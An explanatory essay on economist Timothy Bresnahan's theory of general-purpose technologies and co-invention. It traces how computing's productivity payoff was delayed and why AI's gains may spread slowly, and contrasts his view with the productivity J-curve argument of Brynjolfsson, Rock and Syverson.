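# Timothy Bresnahan on why AI's productivity gains may be slow to reach the whole economy

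## General-purpose technologies, co-invention and the slow payoff from computers

Timothy Bresnahan is an emeritus economist at Stanford University who has spent much of his career studying how businesses use computers. He asks why artificial intelligence (AI), which has already paid off hugely in a few companies, may be slow to raise productivity across a whole economy. His answer grew out of his work on computers in the 1990s and relies on two concepts. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further invention in the industries using it. Co-invention is the invention those industries must do themselves to get value from the technology, such as creating new applications, work processes and business models.

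Economists track productivity with two measures. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, labor and capital together. Nobody can observe total factor productivity directly, so economists estimate its growth as a residual: they take the growth of output and subtract the weighted growth of the inputs, the method in Reed College's *Case of the Day*, a set of teaching notes. A simple identity links the two measures:

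growth in labor productivity = growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour worked)

The last term is capital deepening, meaning more capital per hour worked. If capital's share of income is a third and capital per hour grows by 3% a year, labor productivity rises by 1% a year even if nobody has learned to do anything better. A rush to buy computers can therefore raise labor productivity before firms have worked out how to use them well.

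### Why makers and users both invest too little

Bresnahan developed the idea of the general-purpose technology with Manuel Trajtenberg of Tel Aviv University. In *General Purpose Technologies*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1995, they complained that economic models offered no way to distinguish the microprocessor from one more electronic gadget. They proposed that the technologies that drive whole eras of growth have three features: many downstream industries use them as an input, they have room for continual technical improvement, and they show "innovational complementarities", meaning that an advance in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

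Electric motors are their clearest case. In the United States, they supplied less than 5% of installed horsepower in manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80% by 1930. Cheaper power was only part of the gain. A steam engine drove machinery through belts and shafts, so a factory had to group its machines close to the engine according to how much power they drew. Small electric motors let engineers put each machine where the flow of work required it, but they had to redesign the factory to get that benefit.

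The 1995 model treats this process as a game between one sector that makes the technology and many "application sectors" that buy it. The maker chooses the technology's quality, z. Each application sector chooses how far to advance its own products and methods, T, and pays for the research. The key assumption is that z and T reinforce each other, meaning that the cross-derivative of the user's return with respect to the two is positive. A better chip raises the payoff to another dollar of the user's research, and a more inventive user will buy more of a better chip. Each side therefore does best to invent more when the other does, and this feedback is why these technologies are such powerful sources of growth.

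It also means that a market will supply too little of both kinds of invention. Suppose a better chip would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $150 million to the industries that buy it. If the maker can capture only half of that value, it would lose $25 million, so it won't develop the chip. No single price solves the problem. If the chip sells at its production cost, users keep the whole gain and have full incentive to innovate, but the maker recovers none of its research spending. If the maker could charge each user the full value of the chip, it would have the right incentive to develop it, but users would get no reward for their own inventions.

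Users depend on one another too. A bank that invents a profitable use for computers enlarges the market for chips, and the added revenue pays for better chips that also help hospitals and airlines. The bank has no reason to count those benefits to others when it sets its budget. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proved that, compared with the social optimum, the market produces a worse technology and less invention by users, with the same number of industries or fewer taking part. Their proof assumes that the technology maker's share of the gains does not grow as the technology improves, which they thought plausible but did not establish. One large customer can start the cycle of improvement, and they suggested that the US Defense Department may have done so for microelectronics in the 1950s and 1960s, when it was willing to pay for components more advanced than anyone could yet make.

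Delays arise because each side must guess what the other will invent. In *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, Bresnahan (2012) modeled this as a shortage of "entrepreneurial knowledge", meaning one firm's knowledge of the needs and abilities of other firms or industries. An inventor considers an invention's stand-alone value, minus its research cost, plus a share of the extra value it would have in combination with somebody else's. The inventor multiplies that share by k, the probability of finding a suitable partner invention. If k is low, inventors may never start work on a very valuable combination. Once one side releases a product, the other can examine it, and k rises, so progress tends to come in rounds. Bresnahan argued that entrepreneurial knowledge has typically been scarce in the automation of white-collar work.

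### Co-invention and the move off the mainframe

Bresnahan tested the argument with data in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), written with Shane Greenstein, then at the University of Illinois. They coined "co-invention" for the experimentation and discovery by which users make a technology more valuable, to distinguish it from the original invention. They studied the shift in business computing from mainframes to client/server systems. Until the late 1980s, large organizations ran payroll, accounts and reservations on mainframes, central machines that did nearly all the processing. Client/server systems split that work over a network between desktop computers (the clients) and more powerful shared machines (the servers). Technologists expected a quick changeover because the new systems were supposed to combine the power of a mainframe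 with the ease of a personal computer.

Bresnahan and Greenstein used annual surveys by a research firm, Computer Intelligence Infocorp, to follow 12,545 establishments from 1989 through 1994. All of them had a mainframe in 1989, and together they made up close to 60% of the country's mainframe users. By the broader of the two definitions Bresnahan and Greenstein used, about 7,500 of these sites, or 60%, had begun to add server capacity by 1994. Only 1,857, or 15%, had retired their last mainframe, as far as the data showed.

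Bresnahan and Greenstein used the order in which sites switched to test whether expected benefits or the cost of co-invention drove the timing. The most complex organizations had the most trouble with their mainframes and the most to gain, so they should have gone first if benefits drove the switch. They went last, as expected if the cost of co-invention drove it. Sites doing scientific and engineering calculation started earliest, and their expected wait differed by more than 25% from that of sites running standard business software or complex systems they had written themselves. Oil and gas, chemicals and electrical equipment started and finished early, while banks, insurers, and state and local governments started and finished late. Bresnahan and Greenstein put roughly 20% of establishments in the vanguard and perhaps 45% in the rearguard.

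They also tested two popular explanations for delay, that sellers lock customers in and that in-house computer departments obstruct change to protect their position. Sites with close ties to their mainframe vendor did tend to start later, but there was only very weak evidence that they finished later. Similarly, at complex sites, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of software written in-house lengthened the expected wait before starting by 10% to 15% but did not predict a later finish. These delays look more like the result of people working through a hard problem than of lasting obstruction.

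Cheap hardware was not enough to make firms switch quickly, because hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of the budget of a typical central computing facility. Much of the rest went on people and software, and programmers who knew the new systems usually cost more. Firms also had to change work outside the computer department. A bank's system defines jobs, controls who sees which information and handles the bank's dealings with its customers, so changing the system means redesigning those as well. A chip maker can sell one design tens of millions of times, but an insurer that adopts another's new way of organizing claims handling has to work out at least part of it again. The simplest sites switched first, so their experience was of limited use to the complex ones that followed.

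The study's main limitation is that Bresnahan and Greenstein never observed co-invention costs. They inferred them from a site's industry and the kinds of software it ran, and they inferred the switch from changes in hardware. They also did not measure productivity. They did establish, in a very large sample and against several serious alternative explanations, that organizational complexity predicts delay.

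Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt provided evidence on productivity in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). They used detailed data on US firms, including a survey of managers, to test whether computers, reorganized work, and new products and services are complements, meaning that each raises the return to the others. They found complementarity both in what firms bought and whom they employed, and in how much firms produced from their inputs. An earlier version (1999) reports that heavy computer use went with broader jobs for front-line workers, decisions made lower down, and more self-managing teams. Firms that combined these changes also tended to employ more skilled labor. Well-managed firms may do all of these things at once, so the correlations do not prove that reorganizing would have benefited every firm. But they fit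 the claim that computers are worth much less in a workplace that is otherwise unchanged.

Hospitals are a harsher example. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb describe research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Those in cities with many health-technology workers cut their costs, but only after several years. Hospitals without that local expertise still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had seen little benefit.

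### The productivity paradox

US productivity growth slowed in 1973, when companies were investing heavily in computers. The economist Robert Solow gave the best-known description of the puzzle in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*, dates this "productivity paradox" from the 1970s to the 1990s. Labor productivity in US business grew by 1.5% a year between 1987 and 1995, according to *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*. The long-run American average is about 2%.

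The payoff from computers was slow even though the technology improved quickly. Computer prices fell by more than 17% a year from 1975 to 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, which compounds to a drop of about 98%. The sector that made computers accounted for less than 3% of private output but a third of all US growth in total factor productivity in the 1980s. Hardly any of the gains appeared where people used computers. As late as 1994, a chapter in the National Research Council's *Organizational Linkages* concluded that information technology had not improved the productivity of the US economy or of US firms.

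In a July interview with the Stanford University News Service (1996), Bresnahan gave his own explanation for the slow payoff from computers. He and his students had interviewed middle managers at 80 large companies and found two sorts of change. Procter & Gamble had rebuilt its shipping and inventory systems around Wal-Mart's exacting delivery demands. He guessed that investments like this returned 30% or more but made up only 5% to 10% of computer use in large organizations. The more typical change was like one at Texaco, where somebody in one department bought a personal computer and built a database to pay the electric bills, replacing a fax machine, a telephone and a clerk. Small changes like this add up slowly. He expected computers to take even longer than electricity to find their most productive uses, because white-collar work varies more between organizations than factory work does.

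Labor productivity growth picked up that same year, averaging 2.6% a year from 1996 to 2000, against 1.5% before. Five years at the faster rate left output per hour about 5.5% higher than it would otherwise have been. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) shows labor productivity growing faster than total factor productivity from about mid-1996, as one would expect if investment in equipment outpaced improvements in how it was used. Few people recognized the surge until it was well under way. When the San Francisco Fed's economists reran their statistical model on data ending in 1997, they could not be certain from the results that a period of high growth had begun. High growth lasted into the early 2000s, but growth was low in the 2010s. Output per hour stayed at the higher level it had reached, but the computer raised the growth rate only for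 a limited time.

So years of weak productivity figures are compatible with a large payoff later, but they do not guarantee one. The episode is also a poor guide to how long the next wait will be, because even the length of this delay depends on the starting date chosen. It is about forty years if counted from the 1950s, when businesses were already using mainframes profitably, but less than ten if counted from the late 1980s, when client/server systems reached the prototype stage. We cannot tell from the aggregate figures which wave of computing paid off in 1996. Bresnahan knew the users as well as anyone, yet he was still explaining why the payoff would be slow when it arrived.

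Technologies also differ in what they offer and in how much adaptation they require. Agrawal and his co-authors make this point with a survey of 86,879 US business establishments in 2000. Advanced internet systems, which took expertise to install, spread faster in large cities, where that expertise was easier to find. Email and web browsing needed very little co-invention. Businesses in small towns and rural areas, which had the most to gain from cheap communication, adopted them somewhat faster.

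## Bresnahan's argument about AI, before and after ChatGPT

Whether AI spreads like email or like client/server systems depends on how much co-invention it requires. Bresnahan expects it to require a lot. He gave his reasons in a book chapter in 2021, a journal article in 2024 and a panel discussion in Aspen, Colorado, in August 2024. He argues that AI first made fortunes for a few companies that were already digital, in uses where mistakes do almost no harm. Most firms would have to rebuild their data and software and invent ways of working with a machine that is sometimes wrong, and firms do that kind of inventing slowly.

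### The first big uses

In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), Bresnahan identified two kinds of AI application already in large-scale use. Matching engines pick products that a particular consumer is likely to want. User interfaces, such as voice assistants, make computers easier to use. Together they brought in hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but mostly in the narrow business of producing, distributing and marketing mass-market consumer goods and services.

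Bresnahan argued that these applications did not replace workers task by task. Amazon's website, for example, had always used software to choose which products to show each visitor, so AI improved that software rather than replacing a clerk. He called this capital deepening at the task level. Machines do take over from people, but through system-level substitution, in which a whole new way of producing something displaces an old one. An online store can displace a chain of shops even if none of its machines does a shop assistant's job. What the new system offers its customers matters at least as much as its lower cost. He saw "no good reason" to expect AI to affect the demand for labor differently from earlier computing, which slowly made production more dependent on capital and skill and less on labor.

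One objection is that generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, does take over tasks that people used to do. The chapter appeared a year before the release of ChatGPT, which brought this kind of AI into wide use. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which transcribes the Aspen panel, includes several examples. Carol Corrado, a productivity economist at the Conference Board, a business research group, described companies that load product manuals into a language model and let it answer customers' questions. An investor in the audience said many of her companies used models to write the first draft of their code.

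Bresnahan replied that information technology had been making programmers more productive since assembly language, which he dated to 1952. That is true, but a model that drafts a whole program does far more of the programmer's task than assembly language did. In a 2025 Technology Policy Institute podcast, *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation*, Bresnahan's longtime co-author named coding assistants and general language assistants as two new AI products that people were paying for. Neither fits well with the claim that AI does not substitute for workers at the task level. The 2021 chapter describes the first wave of commercial AI well, but the second less well.

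### Why other firms must rebuild first

The profits from matching engines gave other firms a strong reason to imitate them. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* ("GPT" here means general-purpose technology), Bresnahan (2024) agreed that successful imitators would gain a great deal and that comparable uses throughout the economy would bring a growth boom. But he argued that AI would need further innovations before it could serve many commercial industries in this way. He examined the paths that might lead there, including some that had stalled and some that might open later. Digital transformation, the rebuilding of a firm's data, software and organization around computing, was a key step in all of them. The early uses had succeeded where firms didn't need such a transformation.

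At Aspen he described the most successful users as "pretty purely digital before AI". A search company already records every click and can change how it sells advertisements by changing its code. A hypothetical furniture wholesaler that wants AI to predict its orders is less prepared. Its sales and warehouse systems list the same customers under different names, its buyers haven't written down the discounts they agreed, and nobody has the authority to change an order when the AI forecasts a slow month. The wholesaler would have to fix these problems before even a perfect forecast was much use.

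Corrado gave a related reason why success is hard to copy. A firm can get a rival's technology almost for free, but it must collect its own data, which is expensive. She thought Lyft could follow Uber into ride-hailing because both drew on public transportation data, but a firm can't copy a competitor's supply chain in the same way.

Some statistical evidence supports the link between AI use and earlier digital investment. *AI Adoption in America*, which draws on a 2018 survey of 850,000 US firms, reports that AI use was correlated with the use of cloud computing and robotics. This doesn't show that firms needed the other technologies first, since large and well-run firms may adopt more technology of every kind.

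Office workers' use of ChatGPT is harder to reconcile with Bresnahan's claim, because they adopted it without waiting for their employers to undergo a digital transformation. Corrado cited a Conference Board survey from July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. About 60% of office workers, and 90% of those in marketing, had tried generative AI at work. Most of the marketers said it made them more productive. But Corrado did not expect this to show up much in productivity statistics. She thought gains like those from computers would come only when firms put the technology into a production process or redesigned the process entirely. So the survey shows that people can use AI without a digital transformation, but not that firms can get large gains that way.

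### Mistakes and what they cost

Modern AI is statistical, so some of its answers are wrong. Bresnahan told the Technology Policy Institute panel that this had confined the first high-value applications to low-stakes decisions. If Amazon shows a shopper four products and one is a poor choice, the shopper ignores it. He said that outside targeted advertising and low-price retail, finding an arrangement that lowers the stakes takes "real invention".

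Some invented numbers show how much the stakes matter. The expected cost of errors is the error rate multiplied by the cost of one error. Suppose a system is wrong 1% of the time. If a bad product suggestion costs a store one cent, errors cost the store a hundredth of a cent per suggestion. If a wrong drug dose costs a hospital $50,000 on average, errors cost the hospital $500 per prescription, far more than it could save on labor. The hospital can wait for a better model or invent a procedure, such as having a pharmacist review unusual doses. If the review catches 99 of every 100 errors, the expected cost of errors falls to $5 per prescription with the same model.

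Corrado gave real examples. Companies that use language models for customer service have trained them to flag questions they can't answer and pass those customers to an expert. At factories using Siemens systems, software at first only advised a worker that a dial might need changing. The companies spent years comparing its advice with what the workers did, and let the machine turn the dial by itself once the advice had proved right 99.9% of the time.

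Better models could make some of this invention unnecessary. Models in late 2026 are very accurate on many tasks, but their reliability is uneven, so a firm that needs the right answer every time still has to invent safeguards.

A machine's mistakes should be compared with those of the worker who would otherwise decide. Michael Rosenbaum, another panelist, runs Arena Analytics, a company that predicts how people will perform in a job. He said that people overestimate their own judgment, and recalled getting a job because the man hiring had been to the same graduate school. Where a machine already makes fewer serious mistakes than the person it would replace, high stakes are a reason to use it. The firm would still have to settle who is responsible for the machine's decisions, which takes some co-invention, but much less than Bresnahan's argument implies.

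### How slowly firms invent

In 2024, Bresnahan saw a lot of this invention under way but doubted it was enough to solve the problem in the 2020s. When Corrado said that the factories had taken years to trust the software with one dial, Bresnahan replied, "In the aggregate, decades." He was talking about how firms hand decisions over to machines, not forecasting every gain from AI.

His most recent evidence on co-invention comes from an earlier wave of technology. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Yin (2025), in *New Economic Forces Behind the Value Distribution of Innovation*, studied how firms used the web and the smartphone. They distinguished incremental co-invention, the cheap and fairly safe extension of an existing business, from novel co-invention, the costly and uncertain creation of a new product or service. A radio station that puts its broadcasts online is an example of incremental co-invention.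 Netflix's move from mailing DVDs to streaming was novel co-invention, and the company needed more than seven years to find a reliable process.

If every firm in an industry innovates incrementally, each should gain in proportion to its existing business. Greenstein explains the test in *Private Returns on Technology Adoption*, a column on his blog Digitopoly. The researchers compared the number of listeners in 1993 with the online audience in 2013 for more than 2,000 American radio stations. Stations that had been bigger on the air were bigger online, as the model predicts, and the researchers found no sign of successful novel co-invention. Among about 100 newspapers, the larger titles did somewhat better than in proportion to their size.

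The researchers then estimated the private value of 2,400 leading online properties in 2013, split roughly evenly between websites and smartphone apps. Incremental co-invention accounted for only about 6% of the value they observed. Its share would be under 18% even if all the value in the unobserved long tail of small firms were incremental. Novel co-invention produced the rest, 97% of it in retail trade and four related media and entertainment industries. Healthcare and most of manufacturing were missing. The firms behind these products also clustered in a few places, with 595 headquarters around San Francisco and 422 around New York.

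These results support Bresnahan's claim that large gains are rare and concentrated more strongly than they support his claim that the gains spread slowly. Most of the figures describe a single year, so they cannot show how fast co-invention spreads. They also leave out much of what AI might do. For example, a sample of consumer websites and apps would not include an insurer that used the same technologies to process claims more cheaply. Private value is what the innovating firms earned, which can differ widely from the gain in national productivity.

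It was Greenstein who extended the argument to AI. In the column, he said it would hold if the same pattern continued. In the Technology Policy Institute podcast, recorded in November 2025, he went further and said AI's spread was "a decadal or multi-decadal process" still in its early days. He estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the United States were working on the core inventions, and said that adapting those inventions would take many more people, with knowledge of particular industries as well as technical skill.

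He gave dentistry as an example. A student with some training in neural networks and 10,000 X-rays from a parent's practice could build a program that finds 90% of cavities. Greenstein thought the program would be worth nothing by itself. To be valuable, it has to work with the equipment dentists use across the country and with insurers' fraud checks. It also needs regular, trustworthy updates and has to find much more than cavities. Yet he considered dentistry a promising field, because dentists don't charge for reading X-rays and are glad to be rid of the work.

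Rosenbaum's experience points to faster change. In 2022, Arena took eight months to go from identifying a likely customer to signing a contract. From the last quarter of 2023 the average was 64 days, and he thought ChatGPT had brought a tipping point. About 16% of the US healthcare workforce was on Arena's platform. Bresnahan called this terrific and wished for "another 200 of you", but said such uses were spreading too slowly. This is also one company's account of its own sales, and co-invention only begins when a contract is signed. A more basic objection to Bresnahan's argument is that AI might do some of the co-invention itself, which neither the microprocessor nor the web could do.

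### Why depth in a few firms is not enough

At Aspen, Bresnahan described AI use in the American economy as "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He said that science was going through a revolution that would raise productivity in a couple of decades, and that a couple of dozen companies, the biggest being Meta and Alphabet, had stunning commercial applications. About 6% of companies had an AI application that their management had heard of, he said, and in the other 94% somebody was trying out a language model and finding it useful.

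A technology's effect on the productivity of the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that uses it multiplied by the productivity gain in that share. If AI doubles productivity in firms that produce 2% of output, national productivity rises by 2% (0.02 × 100%). If AI raises productivity by only 20%, but in half the economy, the national gain is 10% (0.5 × 20%), five times as large.

The effect on growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. If the 10% gain arrives over ten years, it adds about one percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be a boom by American standards. Over forty years, the same gain adds about a quarter of a point a year, which hardly anyone would notice. Bresnahan can therefore expect an enormous effect eventually and still doubt that a boom will come soon.

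The example holds each firm's share of the economy fixed, which favors his argument. The gain would also reach 10% if the firms that had doubled their productivity grew until they used a tenth of the country's labor and capital. Slower firms would shrink, so they would not have to invent anything. Some of computing's gains came this way, as online retailers took business from shops. But people want only so much advertising and online shopping, so growth by today's leaders cannot replace progress in hospitals or construction.

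The 6% probably comes from the 2018 survey in *AI Adoption in America*, since Bresnahan credited Kristina McElheran and her colleagues, who work with Census data, for what he knew about these firms. Fewer than 6% of firms in that survey used any of five AI-related technologies. The survey was six years old when he spoke, and it predates ChatGPT. The figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Weighted by employment, adoption was just over 18%, which is closer to the share that belongs in the calculation.

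### Did generative AI change his mind?

When the moderator asked how AI compared with earlier technological revolutions, Bresnahan said that so far it was basically a continuation of the revolution in computers and communications. The most successful users had already been large and digital, he said, and the moderately successful 6% had already been through a digital transformation. He held this view well before ChatGPT. In *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, he and Yin treated the new workplace technologies of the 2010s as the latest wave in a process that was already decades old.

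But he also saw how generative AI might speed things up. Rosenbaum had argued that ChatGPT mattered because it lowered the barriers to data and technology that had existed for years. A hospital worker who draws blood could now question Arena's predictions in plain language, whereas using them had once required a good grasp of mathematics. Bresnahan called this a really important point and gave the personal computer as an example. The PC was moderately valuable while people used it for individual work. In the 1990s the graphical interface, with its windows and icons, made it easy for anybody to use, and it became a way to reach larger systems. He linked this to that decade's burst of economic growth.

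He had two kinds of access in mind. Within a company, more employees, customers and suppliers could use applications that depend on a lot of data. Companies without a large staff of computer experts could use AI at all, by renting it through the cloud or getting it inside business software they were buying anyway. If generative AI turned out like the graphical interface, he said, it "would solve the narrow but deep problem in a good way".

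He was also hopeful about the labor market, where he saw mainly positive effects. He thought many Americans had done badly in high school but could take responsibility for the results of their work instead of just carrying out a narrow job. He considered them underpaid and underused. If generative AI helped employers get more value out of these workers' abilities, economic growth and the distribution of income would both improve.

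This is a change of emphasis within the same theory. User interfaces were already one of the two big uses of AI in his 2021 chapter, and even his hopes for generative AI rest on a comparison with the PC. The new element is a possible shortcut, in which software companies do much of the inventing once and sell the result to thousands of customers, leaving each customer less to invent for itself. That would weaken his early 2024 claim that digital transformation is a key step on every path to wider use, although he did not withdraw the claim at Aspen. Access could also spread without having much effect, just as the radio stations that went online gained little.

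So at Aspen he left the outcome open. He said most companies' shallow use of AI could become like the deep use found in a few, and that this "could be one of the greatest productivity revolutions of all time", but somebody would have to find a way for it to happen fast. Access has widened since then. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

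His latest known public statement on AI is from the panel on August 19, 2024, so his "so-far answer" is more than two years old. RePEc's list of his publications includes nothing on AI after the March 2024 article, and his 2025 paper with Greenstein and Yin is about the web and smartphones.

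## How his view differs from the productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote the 2002 study of computers and reorganized work with Bresnahan, also expects a delay, because he thinks firms must change a great deal before AI makes them more productive. But Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson interpret weak productivity figures more hopefully than Bresnahan does. They argue that firms may already be making the investments that will produce the gain, and that official statistics miss much of this investment.

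### Four explanations for weak productivity

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) asked why productivity was growing so slowly when AI was improving so fast. US labor productivity had grown by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half its rate from 1995 to 2004. They considered four explanations.

One possible explanation was that AI might disappoint, as nuclear power did when it failed to become too cheap to meter. Another was mismeasurement, since people get a lot of value from free apps that add little to measured output. But several studies had found this effect too small to explain the slowdown, and the statistics had also missed many benefits of earlier technologies.

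The gains might also be real but concentrated in a few firms, which waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were targeted advertising and automated trading, where one firm's gain is often partly another's loss. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors doubted that the waste was large enough to cancel the gains. This explanation comes closest to Bresnahan's description of AI use as deep but narrow, although he does not think the leaders' gains are wasted.

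Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson favored implementation lags as the explanation for slow productivity growth despite advances in AI. It takes time to build up enough of a new technology to affect a whole economy, and more time to invent and install everything that has to go with it. Computers did not reach their long-run share of business equipment, about 5%, until the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Online sales made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and were only approaching 10% two decades later. Within firms, the productivity benefits of investment in information technology peaked after about seven years.

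Brynjolfsson and colleagues also showed that productivity growth in one decade barely predicts growth in the next. In US data since 1948, an extra percentage point of annual growth in one decade went with less than a tenth of a point more in the following decade, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Slow growth in the past decade is therefore little reason for pessimism about AI, though the finding doesn't support optimism either.

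They based their optimism partly on an estimate for call centers, which employed about 2.2 million Americans in 2015. If AI let those centers do the same work with 60% fewer people, labor productivity in the whole economy would rise by about 1%. Bresnahan plays down this kind of gain, which comes from replacing workers with AI in particular tasks. But like him, they expected larger gains from the further inventions that AI would prompt.

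### What the statistics miss

The second step of the argument concerns intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as trained staff, useful data and better ways of organizing work. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson explains that if a company pays employees to put up an office building, the national accounts include the building as output. If it pays the same employees to reorganize the company around AI, the accounts include their wages as a cost but usually show no output.

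Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its production process, so output falls to 90. A year later the ten return to their old jobs, and with the new process the firm makes 108 units. Assume that the redesign is worth the 10 units the firm gave up for it, and that interest and wear on the new process amount to the equivalent of 2 units a year.

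| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units the statistics count | 100 | 90 | 108 |
| Value of the redesign work, uncounted | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 108 |
| Measured output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
| True total factor productivity (before = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06 |

During the redesign, the statistics show productivity falling by 10%. Workers are as productive as before, but the statistics don't count the new process that some of them are building. Afterward, measured output per worker jumps by 20%, from 90 units to 108, when the true rise is 8%. The statistics also overstate the gain in total factor productivity. The firm now uses the new process as an extra input, and dividing 108 units by inputs worth 102 gives a gain of about 6%. Because the statistics leave out that input, the whole 8% appears as greater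 efficiency.

Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and later rises above it, in a shape something like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, derived a formula for the error in the growth rate:

true growth − measured growth = Σⱼ (λⱼ/zⱼ − 1) × (zⱼIⱼ/Y) × (g(Iⱼ) − g(K))

Both growth rates on the left refer to total factor productivity. The other symbols are as follows:

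- j is a type of capital, such as software or computers, and Σⱼ means adding up the result for every type.
- zⱼ is the price of one unit of that capital.
- λⱼ is what the unit is worth to the firm once it is installed, including the intangible capital that goes with it and the cost of adjusting to it.
- Iⱼ is the number of units that firms buy in a year, so zⱼIⱼ is their spending on them.
- Y is total measured output.
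- g(Iⱼ) is the growth rate of investment in that type of capital, and g(K) is the growth rate of the capital stock.

If a computer costs $1,000 and needs $2,000 of training and redesign to be useful, λ/z is 3. The first bracket, which is the hidden investment per dollar of visible spending, is then 2. If firms spend 2% of output on such computers, and this investment grows by 20% a year while the capital stock grows by 5%, measured productivity growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth later slows to 3% while the stock grows by 8%, measured growth is too high by 0.2 points.

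The error in measured productivity growth changes sign when investment starts to grow more slowly than the capital stock, which can happen while investment is still rising. The error disappears once the two grow at the same rate, even if firms keep making large intangible investments.

### How large the error might be

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe λ directly, so they estimated it from the stock market. They compared the market values of listed American companies from 1961 to 2017 with their recorded assets. A dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about a dollar of market value, while a dollar of accumulated research and development (R&D) was associated with between $1.85 and $2.98, depending on what else they controlled for. They treated the excess as a sign of hidden capital.

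A large stock of unmeasured capital does not by itself distort measured productivity growth. Firms have invested steadily in R&D for decades, so the unmeasured investment and capital stock tied to R&D should be growing at similar rates, and Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson expected little error from them. They found substantial and continuing effects from software, and smaller ones from computer hardware. In the published version of their paper (2021), they estimated that counting the intangible capital tied to software and hardware would raise the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

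That is a very large correction, and it depends on share prices being a good guide to hidden capital. The model assumes competitive firms and correct market prices. If investors value a software company highly because it has few competitors, or because they are too optimistic about its future, the method can count that extra value as useful investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues made only a rough calculation for AI itself. US economic growth averaged 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, compared with 2.72% from 2000 to 2007. The 0.55-percentage-point difference came to $107 billion of output in 2017. Companies' measurable investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment would have had to be about 2.7 to 4.1 times as large to account for the missing output. The researchers thought this plausible because an earlier study had found that a dollar of computer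 capital was associated with as much as $11.80 of market value.

That calculation shows what it would take for AI to explain the slowdown, but it isn't evidence that AI did. It also favors AI as an explanation, because $107 billion of hidden investment in 2017 lowers that year's growth by 0.55 points only if there was none in 2016. The researchers accepted that earlier AI spending was too small to explain much of the slowdown, and concluded that AI might only then be starting to affect the statistics.

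### The dip in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the J-curve inside individual businesses. Bresnahan drew on Kristina McElheran's Census work at Aspen, and Brynjolfsson is a co-author of the 2025 study. The team used a 2021 Census survey of manufacturing plant managers about AI in work such as quality control and equipment maintenance, and followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. The AI was mostly for prediction and machine vision, and the data predate ChatGPT.

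The researchers combined managers' answers into an index of AI use. Among plants of similar size, age, equipment and management, total factor productivity was about 1.3% lower for each standard deviation of additional AI use. When they compared firms with their own earlier performance, it was about 2% lower per standard deviation.

Plants that choose AI may differ from others in ways these comparisons miss, so the researchers used a third method, based on whether managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants that did not report this barrier used more AI, and the researchers assumed that the barrier affected productivity only through AI use. They could not prove this, but they checked it in single-plant firms and in workshops that make small custom batches. There, having the expertise made no clear difference to either AI use or productivity.

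This method gave a far larger loss of 0.59 log points. The paper describes this as roughly 60%, but 0.59 log points is a fall of about 45%. The estimate applies to the roughly 3% of plants that used AI heavily only because they saw no skills gap, not to the typical factory. These plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalized. The researchers suggest that they had too little good data to train AI on, which fits Bresnahan's argument that digital transformation has to come first.

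Plants at least 25 years old did worst. Many gave up practices that had helped them run well, such as reviewing performance figures with frontline workers, and this accounted for about a third of their productivity loss. More generally, AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. Firms trying to enter new markets lost less productivity.

Firms that were using AI by 2017 and were still operating in 2021 later grew faster than other firms in sales, employment and output per worker, although older firms gained less. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the dip because it leaves out firms that closed, and because early adopters may have had better prospects anyway.

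McElheran and colleagues attributed the early losses mainly to real disruption, not to uncounted investment. In the example of the 100 workers, the 90 who stayed in production would also have made fewer units because the redesign disrupted their work. So the study supports the claim that performance gets worse before it gets better, but does not show that the statistics are missing a large investment.

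### Investment under way or inventions still to come

Bresnahan has published no known reply to the J-curve paper, so any comparison must rely on his general argument. He shares most of its premises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took their definition of a general-purpose technology from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, and they too attributed the delay partly to inventions that users had yet to make. Neither side thinks a few years of weak productivity growth show that AI will fail.

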